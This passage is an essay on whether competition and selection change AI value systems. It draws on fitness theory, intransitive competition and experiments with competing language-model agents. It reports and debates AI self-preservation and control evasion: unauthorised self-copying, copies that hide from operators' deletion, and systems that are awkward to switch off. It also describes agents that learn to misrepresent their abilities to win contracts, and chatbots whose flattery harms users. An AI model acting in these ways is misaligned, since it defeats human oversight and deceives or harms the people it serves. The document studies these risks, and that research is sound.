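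Dominance becomes less likely as the number of environments grows. If a coin toss decided which of two systems grew faster in each environment, one would dominate the other in half of cases with two environments and in one-sixteenth of cases with five. Dominance is probably more common among real systems, since an agent that does its job well in one market often does it well in others.

Whether value systems can be ranked also depends on which environments count as relevant. Metz and colleagues point out that biologists often justify a measure of fitness on the grounds that greater efficiency helps "in any relevant environment", but rarely state that condition explicitly. Metz and colleagues count only environments that some possible resident would create, so a weakness that would show up only in a market no possible resident would create doesn't affect the ranking. But a new kind of AI could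 create a market no earlier system would have created, and a value system that had dominated its rivals might do badly there.

### When a single score exists

Biologists have often assumed that selection maximises something, such as energy intake or lifetime offspring. An optimisation principle is a single score of types that selection always raises, whichever types are available. Metz and colleagues proved that one exists if and only if there are two functions, ψ and φ, such that

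sign ρ(X, E) = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)].

As before, ρ(X, E) is the invasion fitness of type X in environment E. The number ψ(X) is the type's score, and φ(E) measures the quality of the environment. A rare type grows if ψ(X) + φ(E) > 0.

In the formula, a single number captures everything about a type's traits that affects whether it can grow, and a higher number always helps. The same is true of the environment. Metz and colleagues showed that either of these conditions implies the other. The formula restricts only the sign of ρ, so growth rates can depend on types and environments in much more complicated ways.

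Value systems can be ranked in a market with one scarce input. Suppose all AI lineages rent identical chips and differ only in how much they earn per chip-hour. A lineage grows if it earns more than the rent, so its score is its earnings and the quality of the environment is minus the rent. A lineage that earns $3.00 per chip-hour expands until it has bid the rent up to $3.00. An entrant that earns $3.20 can then grow until it has bid the rent up to $3.20. The first lineage now loses 20 cents on every chip-hour and shrinks.

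The proof that the formula gives an optimisation principle follows the same steps:

1. A resident X neither grows nor shrinks in the environment it creates, so ψ(X) + φ(E) = 0 there. The quality of that environment is therefore −ψ(X).
2. The fitness of a rare entrant Y has the sign of ψ(Y) + φ(E), which equals ψ(Y) − ψ(X). Y can enter only if its score is higher than X's.
3. If X and Y coexisted, both would need zero growth in the same environment, so they would need equal scores. A higher-scoring entrant therefore replaces the resident.

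The converse also holds. If a score ψ works for every set of available types, it works when only X and Y are available, so Y can enter against X exactly when ψ(Y) is higher than ψ(X). Setting φ to −ψ(X) in the environment X creates then gives the formula.

The first step also means that the quality of the environment, which is minus the resident's score, falls every time selection raises that score. Selection therefore makes the environment as poor as the survivors can tolerate. Metz and colleagues call this a pessimisation or *Verelendung* principle, after the German word for impoverishment.

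They illustrate it with birds that compete for a fixed number of nest sites. Suppose there are 1,000 sites, each nesting bird raises three young, and half of all birds survive the winter. In spring, 2,000 birds compete for the sites and half miss out. If a type that raises four young takes over, 2,500 birds compete for the same 1,000 sites and 60% miss out.

In the chip market, rent rises to the most that any lineage can pay, so the lineages keep no surplus, while chip owners do very well. A hospital that gets $2 of value from a chip-hour can no longer afford one, even if it could when rents were lower. AIs whose value system led them to spend some of their earnings on patients would also be priced out as soon as a rival put that share of its earnings toward rent.

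### Two inputs, or a law that responds

There may be no single score that ranks lineages if they need two scarce inputs. Suppose two lineages each earn $12 per task. One uses two chip-hours and one unit of electricity per task, and the other uses one chip-hour and two units. When the first is established, it mainly bids up the price of chips, say to $5 per chip-hour, while electricity costs $2 per unit. Its inputs then cost $12 per task, but the other lineage's cost only $9, so the other can enter. When the second is established, the prices are reversed and the first can enter. The two coexist when both inputs cost $4.

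A law can add a second dimension too, but only if it responds to what the lineages do. Suppose honest agents earn $4.00 per chip-hour and deceptive agents earn $5.00 before fines. The deceptive agents win if fines always average $0.50, which lowers their score to $4.50, but lose if fines always average $1.50, which lowers it to $3.50. Each law still produces a clear ranking.

Now suppose fines rise steadily from $0.50 when deception is rare to $1.50 when every agent deceives. Deceptive agents can enter an honest market, where they keep $4.50 and the rent is $4.00. Honest agents can enter a deceptive market, where the rent has fallen to $3.50. The two types settle at equal shares. If deceptive agents instead weakened enforcement as they spread, so that fines fell from $1.50 to $0.50, neither type could enter a market held by the other. Competition might therefore favour deception under any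 fixed law with low fines, but whether it does so might have no general answer once AI systems influence the law.

Even when an environment acts through a single quantity, it ranks types only if more of that quantity helps every type. *When does evolution Optimise?*, a set of lecture slides by Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, compares three versions of a model in which strains of a disease compete for uninfected hosts. More hosts give a strain more to infect, but crowding also kills hosts and cuts infections short. A single score can rank the strains if deaths from crowding rise in proportion to the number of uninfected hosts, but not if they rise with the square of that number, because each strain then has its own ideal density of hosts. If infected hosts add to the crowding too, the environment has two dimensions.

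Metz and colleagues concluded that optimisation principles are rather special, and appear so often in published models only because of how researchers build them. Rohr and Loeuille add that it is still unclear how the theorem's mathematical conditions translate into biology. It is also unclear how they translate to AI markets, where nobody has measured how many separate quantities determine whether a new system can grow.

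Optimisation arguments still often seem to work. *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* (Gyllenberg, Metz and Service, 2011) explains why. An evolutionarily stable strategy is the best one in its own environment, so someone who measures that environment and looks for the best strategy will often find the one already there. But this doesn't predict what will happen if the environment changes, as it does when people start fishing a stock more heavily.

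The same paper explains why a score must work for any set of available types. Without that requirement, anyone could find out which type wins, invent a score that is highest for that type, and claim that selection maximises it. Such a score could always be constructed, but it would be useless for prediction.

Researchers can directly test whether a fixed list of AI systems can be ranked. An optimisation principle, meaning a single ranking that predicts which systems can enter against which, cannot exist if two systems can each enter against the other, if neither can, or if several form a circle in which each beats the next. Gyllenberg and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, only these failures and borderline versions of them can prevent such a ranking. With ten systems, researchers could try each as a rare entrant against each of the other nine, which takes 90 trials.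 If no failure appeared, a single ranking would predict every result, though it could still fail if an eleventh system were added.

### Competition in a circle

In the hawk–dove game and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the types can't be ranked because neither always wins. A ranking can also fail even when every pair has a clear winner. In intransitive competition, A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

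Suppose three AI value systems lead to different ways of handling property. Builders want to produce as much as possible, so they spend nothing on defence and make 10 units per cycle. Raiders take from anyone who can't stop them. They spend 3 units on raiding, which leaves 7, and take 5 from each builder they meet. They also take 5 from each other, which cancels out. Guards prioritise keeping what they have, so they spend 2 units on defence, keep 8 and lose nothing to raiders.

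| | Against a builder | Against a raider | Against a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder earns | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Raider earns | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Guard earns | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In a market of builders, a rare raider earns 12 while the builders earn 10, so raiders spread and take over. They then have only each other to rob and earn 7, so guards, who earn 8, replace them. Once the raiders are gone, defence is a waste of money, so builders, who earn 10 among guards, take over again.

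A single score would have to rise at each of these steps and still end where it began, which is impossible. But someone who saw only the first two replacements might well conclude that guards were the most competitive of the three.

If all three types are present from the start and their shares change smoothly with earnings, the shares keep cycling. Over time they average 20% builders, 40% raiders and 40% guards. Rewarding one type can help another. If guards receive a bounty of 1 unit whenever they meet a raider, only the builders' share goes up, and the mixture settles at about 27% builders, 33% raiders and 40% guards.

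In a small market, the circle may end when one type dies out by chance, and the survivor depends on which type is lost first. If the last raider fails while guards are common, builders replace the guards and no remaining rival can displace them. If guards disappear first, raiders win, and if builders disappear first, guards win.

A more flexible agent wouldn't necessarily end the cycle. Suppose a new system behaves like a builder but uses 0.3 units to watch for raiders, and defends itself only when it meets one. It earns 7.7 among raiders and replaces them. But it earns only 9.7 when there are no raiders, so builders that don't watch replace it, and raiders can then return.

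Circles can also arise from users' preferences, even if each user is consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of users then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. A developer that always switched to whichever model most users preferred to its current one could go from B to A to C and back to B.

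*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) hypothesizes that in people's preferences between language models' answers, general qualities such as safety and truthfulness produce a hierarchy, while features such as brevity and style can produce loops. If so, competition for users might rank models consistently on truthfulness while their styles keep cycling.

### A yeast that lost to its ancestor

The clearest experimental example of a circle within one line of descent is in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* (2020). Buskirk, Rokes and Lang studied one of about 600 yeast populations that had evolved for 1,000 generations in an earlier experiment. To their surprise, a yeast from the end of that experiment lost to the original ancestor.

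The team revived yeast frozen at generations 0, 335 and 1,000, which they called Early, Intermediate and Late. They mixed two types at a time in various proportions and let them compete for 50 generations.

| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| Intermediate against Early | Intermediate has a 3.8% advantage |
| Late against Intermediate | Late has a 1.2% advantage |
| Late against Early, expected | Late has an advantage of about 5.0% |
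| Late against Early, observed | Late often loses, but can win if it starts common enough |
| Late against Early without its virus | Late has a 4.3% advantage at every starting share |

The virus in the last row lives inside yeast cells. It makes a toxin that kills other yeast, and it protects its host from that toxin. By generation 335, the virus in this population no longer made the toxin, and by generation 1,000 it no longer protected its host either. The yeast itself had improved, since it outcompeted virus-free ancestors, but it had become vulnerable to a toxin that none of its recent rivals made.

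Selection on the yeast doesn't seem to have caused these losses, because the viral mutations the team tested had no measurable effect on the host's growth when there was no toxin. But about a hundred virus particles compete inside each cell, and mutants that no longer made the toxin outcompeted particles that did. The team suspects that immunity disappeared in a similar way once nothing was making the toxin.

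Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, say the result confirms that natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness. Early and Late are incomparable under dominance, because Late is fitter without the toxin and Early is fitter with enough of it. Friedman, in *Evolution's Game of Rock-Paper-Scissors*, quotes Lang's view that progress in evolution "may be illusory". That is a broad conclusion to draw from one population. Of 142 related populations, about half had lost some or all of their killing ability and about 10% had also lost immunity, so the conditions for such reversals were common. But Buskirk and colleagues demonstrated the reversal only once, and they know of no other convincing case within a single line of descent.

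Old AI models can return to compete with their successors, unlike extinct ancestors in nature. Developers can easily store them, and anyone who has downloaded an open model can run it years later. If a lineage of trading agents had dropped its defences against a trick that everyone had stopped using, an old model that still used the trick could beat it. To test whether newer systems are more competitive in general, researchers would need to run them against distant predecessors as well as the versions they replaced.

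### Why similar competitors tend to form hierarchies

Circles are easy to invent but seem to be fairly rare. *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity* (Cebra and Strang, 2022) cites a review of 265 elections. Majority preferences went in a circle in about 10% of them, mostly where there were few voters. The paper's general explanation is that sufficiently similar competitors can nearly always be ranked if the advantage of one over another changes smoothly with their traits.

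Competitors are easier to rank when they are similar, because a smooth function is almost linear over a short distance. When one competitor's advantage over another depends linearly on their traits, it equals the difference between their ratings, which rules out cycles where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Cycles come from interactions between different traits, such as one competitor's speed and the other's defences. As competitors become more alike, these interactions shrink faster than the differences in rating.

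Suppose A, B and C are a distance *d* apart and have ratings of 2*d*, *d* and 0. An interaction between their traits gives an extra *d*² to A against B, to B against C, and to C against A.

| *d* | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | A's lead over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 12 | −3 | Circle |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | A, then B, then C |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.19 | A, then B, then C |

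At a distance of 0.1, A's lead over C is almost exactly the difference in their ratings, 0.2.

Cebra and Strang (2024) proved in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* that the chance of a complete hierarchy approaches 100% as a population becomes more uniform, provided that some direction of change still brings a general advantage. They also simulated populations that evolved by selection and small mutations, and measured circularity, the fraction of the pattern of advantages that no set of ratings can explain. In the prisoner's dilemma, circularity fell rapidly to zero. In chicken, where two players each hope the other will swerve first, it rose sharply before falling to about 10%. With mutations ten times as large, it stayed near 40% because the population remained too diverse.

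Ratings don't always predict the results of contests, even between close relatives. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, compared strains of *E. coli* that each carried one or two of five beneficial mutations. In about 80% of the pairs they tested, a strain's advantage changed with its share of the population. When they predicted how two strains would compete from how each did against a third, several predictions were wrong, typically by around 20% per growth cycle. Such errors don't necessarily produce circles, since a strain can win by more or less than expected and keep its place in the ranking.

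### Whether AI value systems are similar enough

Some AI systems are probably similar enough for their values to be ranked. Successive versions of one model often share training data, customers and ways of earning money, so small differences in their values might produce small, consistent differences in growth. Competition may also make rival developers' systems more alike, as each developer copies what works.

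A consistent ranking among systems trained in similar ways doesn't show how they would do against a rival designed to exploit their shared weaknesses. In the game of Go, according to Cebra and Strang, programs that the AI company DeepMind trained to win formed a clear hierarchy, but results among a deliberately varied set of programs were highly circular (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). Other researchers later built programs that defeat superhuman Go systems but lose to amateur human players.

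AI values may also break the assumption of smoothness. An agent that never lies and one that lies once in 10,000 conversations behave almost identically, but if a regulator shuts down any system caught lying, that small difference can decide whether a lineage survives. Similarly, a few mutations in a virus determined whether the yeast were immune or died. Absolute constraints, licences and winner-take-all contracts can all turn a small difference in behaviour into a large difference in success.

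The argument is also weaker once competing systems are near the best compromise between several traits. No small change then brings a general advantage, so as the systems become more similar, differences in rating shrink as fast as the interactions that make rankings circular. Some circularity can therefore remain however similar the systems become. Clear rankings are more likely while AI systems still have obvious ways to improve, such as doing the same work with less compute.

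But a ranking at that stage might reflect running costs and have little to do with values, as with the honest models whose developer happened to own cheap power stations. Researchers would need to compare systems that differ in little but their values to find out whether competition ranks the values themselves.

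## Whether AI populations are under selection, and what experiments show

Companies and users copy some AI systems and abandon others, so AI populations are under selection at least in a weak sense. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this selection may come to dominate AI development and will tend to make AI systems selfish. Critics reply that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, and can select for unselfishness. Both sides have argued mainly from biology, but a few experiments have now put groups of language-model agents into competition.

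### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has six steps:

1. Many AI systems will exist, and they will differ in their goals, constraints and abilities, because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to their own needs.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify and imitate whatever worked before.
3. Some systems will spread further than others.
4. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, which spreads an organism's own kind at the expense of others.
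5. The conditions that make helping others pay in nature will mostly not hold between advanced AI systems and humans.
6. Competition will be strong enough, and human control weak enough, for selection to override what developers want.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions, and few people dispute that AI systems can meet them. The conclusion depends mostly on the other three steps.

Hendrycks illustrates the fourth step by comparing an AI agent that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught. They may behave identically for months, but only the second can commit a profitable crime when it would go unnoticed. Similarly, a company may keep a system that is awkward to switch off long after the company would have replaced one that was easier to switch off.

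The fifth step covers the usual biological explanations of altruism. Reciprocity gives AI systems a reason to help humans only while humans can offer something in return. Kin selection favours helping relatives, and humans aren't related to AI systems. Cooperative groups may outcompete less cooperative ones, but a successful group of AI systems needn't include any humans.

The sixth step depends on competition and speed. Companies that keep a human in charge of every decision may lose to companies that don't. AI generations can also be very short. A system that altered itself every hour would go through 8,760 generations in a year, which would take humans about 219,000 years at 25 years per generation. But fast generations produce little selection if the variants are all equally successful. Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, and he proposes ways to prevent it, including designing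 AI systems' motives carefully and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

### Breeding and wild evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accepted that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but denied that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because for generations people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

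Boudry and Friederich think the meaning of "natural selection" changes partway through Hendrycks's argument. The first three steps use a broad definition that includes breeding, but the fourth is plausible only for selection without a breeder. Whether there is a breeder matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread, even if it may matter little to biological theory.

Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. They would "go feral" if they began copying themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that such systems would probably become selfish and dangerous if they then varied and competed for resources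 over many generations.

They also describe how AI development differs from typical evolution in the wild. Developers make large, planned changes, while most mutations are small and unplanned. Developers also borrow ideas from rivals, such as a method for training honest models, so honesty can spread even while the lineage where it began loses share.

A domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, because its traits depend on what its breeders want. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI weapons to be as lethal as possible while fully controlling their reproduction.

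It also depends on whether competition lets them have it. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete fiercely and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades. In both industries, regulators, courts or customers punished unsafe companies.

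The comparison is weaker where failures are hard to see. Everyone notices a plane crash, but a customer may never learn that an AI adviser recommended a worse product for a commission. Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences. AI has far more uses than a nuclear reactor, so regulators can't easily list everything that might go wrong, and AI systems are opaque to the people who build them. They reply to the concern about opacity that breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. Some of those breeders' experiments went badly, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

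Another objection is that a clever AI system might pretend to be docile so that people keep it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system with this plan must already be selfish, so selection wouldn't explain its selfishness. This is a good answer for systems that plan to deceive, but selection can also favour systems that mislead evaluators without planning anything. In Harris's model, programs gain compute by deceiving humans, whether or not the deception is intentional.

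The reply is weakest for AI systems that design their own successors. Boudry and Friederich argue that such systems would direct their evolution with foresight, so selection still wouldn't be blind. But dogs became friendly to humans because humans chose which traits to breed for, and an AI with foresight might choose quite different traits for its successors.

### Two meanings of selfishness

The dispute is easier to follow if we separate two senses of "selfish", since a system can be selfish in one sense and not the other. In the evolutionary sense, a system is selfish if its behaviour raises its own share of the population while disadvantaging others, and in the everyday sense, it is selfish if it cares only about itself.

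| | Gains share at others' cost | Doesn't gain share at others' cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about itself | Sabotages a rival to avoid replacement | Leaves its rivals alone because it wants to avoid punishment |
| Has other aims, or none | Lies to win contracts and gives the profits to a hospital | Gives up a contract so that a rival can finish urgent work |

Hendrycks uses "selfish" in the evolutionary sense and says that it requires no selfish intent. By his definition, an AI system that does a job more cheaply and leaves a worker unemployed may be acting selfishly. This makes the fourth step easier to accept. But he also makes a claim about motives, predicting that the most influential systems will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. Selection for selfish behaviour doesn't establish that they will lack this motivation, since the agent that lies for the hospital would spread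 just as well.

Boudry and Friederich warn about a related confusion over "selfish genes", the biologist Richard Dawkins's metaphor for genes that spread because of their effects. In a sense, a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by making the dogs cute, but that doesn't make the dogs selfish.

Motives still matter because they largely determine what the winner does with its resources once it no longer has to compete. Patients may do very well if the agent that supports the hospital wins, but they get nothing if the agent that cares only about itself wins by the same methods.

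Heylighen traces animals' selfish motives to their need to survive and reproduce, whereas people select AI systems for usefulness. In his view, this makes the systems submissive, and the danger is that they please users too much. Some people have developed psychosis or killed themselves after chatbots encouraged their unhealthy beliefs. If flattery keeps users coming back while harming them, it is selfish in the evolutionary sense even though the chatbot has no selfish motive. The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao make a similar distinction in the title of their 2026 article, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*.

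Altruism has the same two senses, and selection doesn't always work against it. A comment on the forum post *AI and Evolution* points out that groups of altruistic AI systems can outcompete groups of selfish ones, even though selfish systems do better within any mixed group. Suppose two separate markets have 100 agents each, with 80 helpers in the first and 20 in the second. Each agent's growth factor is 1 plus the fraction of helpers in its market, minus 0.1 if the agent is a helper.

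| | Helpers | Others | Helpers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First market | 80 → 136 | 20 → 36 | 80% → 79% |
| Second market | 20 → 22 | 80 → 96 | 20% → 19% |
| Both together | 100 → 158 | 100 → 132 | 50% → 54% |

Helpers lose share within each market but gain share overall, because the market with more helpers grows faster. The gain won't last unless helpers keep finding each other and excluding non-helpers. Even then, they may help only other AI systems, as Hendrycks expects.

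### Whether breeders can keep control

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw almost the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to the technology site Stuff, they accept that keeping breeder-like control would make a catastrophe less likely, but doubt that people will keep it.

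One reason is that the traits people select for in AI may weaken their control over it. Developers select for intelligence, and a more intelligent system may be better at deceiving them, whereas a cow bred to give more milk is no better at escaping from the farm. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, while selection for intelligence could make AI harder to control.

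Another reason is that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI system are running, and ten of them have an inherited ability to hide. In each cycle, operators delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only 40% of the hidden ones, and the survivors double. The number of ordinary copies falls by 98% each cycle, and they are almost certainly gone after four. Over the same four cycles, the hidden copies grow by 20% per cycle, from ten to about 21. Deleting ordinary copies faster wouldn't stop this growth, but deleting more than half of the hidden copies each cycle would eventually eliminate them.

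The example assumes that copies able to hide already exist and pass on the ability. If all million copies were identical and easy to find, they would die out before anything could evolve. Müller and colleagues recommend complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction, which would stop the process before such variants appeared.

Boudry responded in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and in a letter to the journal that published the original paper. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought it was further away than Müller and colleagues suggested. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and that some have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledged that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but worried that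 self-copying makes an ecosystem scenario possible. That scenario would still require copies that differ in heritable ways and can keep enough computing power to go on reproducing.

They also argue that even breeding can go wrong, because evaluators will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and tests can miss rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no such failure. A million copies that each do one task a day would fail this way about ten times a day in total.

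Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that animal breeders also had only outward traits to go by. He is right that selecting on outward traits is nothing new, but an AI developer who misses a dangerous trait can release many identical copies of the system that has it, which a dog breeder can't do.

His more basic objection is that AI systems don't really deceive anyone, because they have no interests to serve. A moth with misleading wing patterns leaves more descendants if the patterns fool predators, so the deception benefits its genes. In his view, a language model in use gets no comparable benefit, because its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives people.

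This may be true of a single running copy, but it is less convincing for a lineage. If developers keep whichever version or prompt brings in the most money, and misleading customers brings in money, then deception affects what gets copied, even if the copies have no information about this selection and no goal of being copied.

The two sides now agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and he suggests that docile AI systems may have to hunt down any feral ones. The two sides still disagree mainly about how close the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeding and wild evolution without a way to measure it. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its ability to evolve, as well as doing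 the usual checks on the model itself.

### Selection in a market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a population that meets Lewontin's conditions. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents had to multiply the same two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. The first 20 prompts were variations on a plain instruction to answer arithmetic questions. When an agent went bankrupt, the model rewrote a successful agent's prompt "with variation", and a new agent started with the result and inherited nothing else.

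Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. The team compared three sets of rules:

- In the accuracy market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer.
- In the token market, wrong answers were free, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they produced (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).
- In the neutral condition, agents had no money, and two chosen at random were replaced in each round.

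In the two markets, an agent whose balance fell below zero was removed, and its replacement's prompt came from one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round. In the neutral condition, the prompt could come from any agent. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and nobody told them or the model that rewrote the prompts how the market worked, so they couldn't plan to exploit the rules.

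The team ran each condition ten times. The table gives the averages.

| | Accuracy market | Neutral condition | Token market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 67% | 10% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 310 | 309 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 383 | 160 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
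| Largest lineage's share of agents | 47% | 32% | 93% |

At the start, the two markets were about equally harsh. An agent that was right 37% of the time lost an average of 215 units per round in the accuracy market, and an agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 in the token market. Either would typically go bankrupt in about five rounds. To break even, agents had to be right 80% of the time in the first market or use no more than 100 tokens in the second. By the last round, the average agent was earning 70 units per round in the accuracy market but still losing 60 in the token market.

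Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though nothing there rewarded wrong answers. The model does better at arithmetic when it writes out its working, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use were correlated at 0.82. Selection for short answers therefore also removed the ability to give correct ones. One late prompt in the token market contained the sentence "Silence is mandatory", while late prompts in the accuracy market contained instructions to work step by step and check calculations.

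In the neutral condition, which had no selection, accuracy also rose, from 38% to 67%, perhaps because rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate. With only ten runs, this rise wasn't statistically significant. In the last round, accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the neutral condition, and so did token use in the token market. The accuracy market's higher token use did not differ significantly from the neutral condition's, so rewriting or chance may explain it.

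A simple comparison of last-round accuracy may understate selection in the accuracy market. Each run in that market had only about 19 replacements, compared with 48 in the neutral condition, so rewriting had fewer chances to change the prompts.

The neutral condition also shows how far a lineage can spread by luck. Each founder began with 5% of the population, and the largest lineage ended with 32% on average, though nothing favoured it. Someone who saw only that result might attribute the lineage's growth to its values. In the token market, the whole final population descended from a single founder in eight of ten runs, compared with none of the runs in the neutral condition.

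Neither kind of evolved agent does better than the other in both markets. In the token market, the average agent from the accuracy market would lose 343 units per round, while the token market's own agents lose 60. In the accuracy market, the average agent from the token market would lose 350.

The agents never traded or communicated, so an agent's income didn't depend on its rivals. Rivals mattered only when the five most profitable survivors were picked as possible parents. The experiment therefore didn't test the kinds of frequency dependence that make it impossible to rank the competitors in some contests.

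### What the arithmetic market tells about the dispute

Both sides can find support in the experiment. The accuracy market fits Boudry and Friederich's view, because competition made agents more useful once errors were penalized. The token market fits the warning from Müller and colleagues that selecting for one trait can change another. People set the rules in both markets, so by either side's definition the experiment was closer to breeding than to wild evolution, but the token market still produced calculators that were wrong 90% of the time.

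The agents in the token market were also selfish in the evolutionary sense without having a selfish motive. They lasted longer by taking the fee and giving useless answers, but didn't know that they had rivals or could go bankrupt.

Real customers would probably stop paying for wrong answers if anyone checked them. Suppose buyers charged agents for tokens but also checked some answers and fined agents 500 for each error found. The average agent from the accuracy market would do better than the average agent from the token market only if buyers checked more than about two-thirds of the answers. Agents between these extremes might do better than either, and Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that charge for both tokens and errors. Legal or medical advice is much harder to check than arithmetic, which is easy.

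Whether the experiment selected values depends on how broadly values are defined. A prompt that puts accuracy before speed fits the broad definition of a value system, because it expresses a systematic preference and affected how an agent used its tokens. But selection depended only on the answers and the number of tokens. The model itself never changed, so selection couldn't affect any values it had acquired in training. The experiment also can't show that AI systems outside the laboratory are under strong selection, because Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately built a population that was.

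### Other experiments with competing models

Pilgrim and colleagues describe several related experiments, which differ in what they rewarded and in what changed.

| Experiment | What counted as success | What changed or passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic markets | Profit | The text of the prompt |
| Donor game | Payoff in the game | Strategies, through advice from survivors |
| Bidding for contracts | Contracts won | Each agent's own instructions |
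| Competing for an audience | Audience approval | The model's weights, through training |

In the donor game, agents decide how much to give up so that another agent receives more. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play it for ten generations. The top half survived each generation, and new agents formed their strategies after hearing the survivors' advice. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those based on GPT-4o, while agents based on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable increase.

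The rules of selection were the same for all three models, so the difference must come from how each model played or used advice. This fits García and van Veelen's argument that the level of cooperation depends on how new strategies arise. Unlike in the arithmetic markets, an agent's payoff in this game also depends on how generous the others are, so a strategy's success depends on the mix of strategies. But the experiment had no neutral condition, so, as Pilgrim and colleagues note, some of the change may have come from a bias in how agents wrote new strategies rather than from selection.

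Ying and colleagues (2026) let agents bid against each other for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. The population didn't change through bankruptcy and replacement, so the deception came from individual agents learning under competition. The experiment shows that deception can win contracts in such a market, but not that selection alone would have produced it. The advantage may also depend on how rivals behave. If every bidder exaggerates, exaggeration no longer sets any of them apart, and buyers have a reason to discount all the bids.

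El and Zou (2025) trained models to win audience approval in a competitive setting and found that harmful behaviour increased as well. This is closer to a change in values than anything in the arithmetic markets, because training altered the models themselves. But the increase doesn't show what motivates the models. A model that has learned to exaggerate because audiences like it may have no goal beyond producing the kind of answer that training rewarded.

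To test values themselves, researchers could give equally able agents different ultimate goals, such as profit for its own sake and profit for a hospital, and track each goal's share. A neutral condition would measure the effects of luck and rewriting. The researchers could then end the competition and let the survivors spend what they had earned. If agents that started out earning for the hospital no longer gave it any money, competition or rewriting would have changed their ultimate goal, not only their methods.

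## Forecasts that competition will change AI values

The arithmetic markets ran for 25 rounds, whereas forecasts about AI values often cover centuries or billions of years. These forecasts therefore depend on arguments about where competition would lead if it continued.

Four works make the pessimistic case. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a race to settle the stars in which the leading settlers come to value little except staying ahead. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes economies in which efficient minds displace minds that enjoy life. Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) argues more generally that competitors tend to give up any value they can exchange for an advantage. Joe Carlsmith's July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?" discusses "locusts", his name for value systems devoted only to growing and consuming resources as fast as possible.

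| | What counts as success | Rivals and environment | Period | How values pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Newly settled stars | Settlers racing for stars that nobody owns | Long enough for the fastest to lead | Inheritance with occasional changes |
| Bostrom | Resources | Agents that maximise growth, with no authority over everyone | The long run, which may be short if minds copy quickly | Near-perfect copying, but minds may change as they learn |
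| Alexander | Whatever the competition rewards | Any rivals that can't agree on limits | Until competitors have nothing left to give up | Competitors that keep other values die out |
| Carlsmith | Power and resources | Locusts, where waste may buy speed | The very long term | Agents direct successors and AI labour towards their own goals |

### Two kinds of harm from competition

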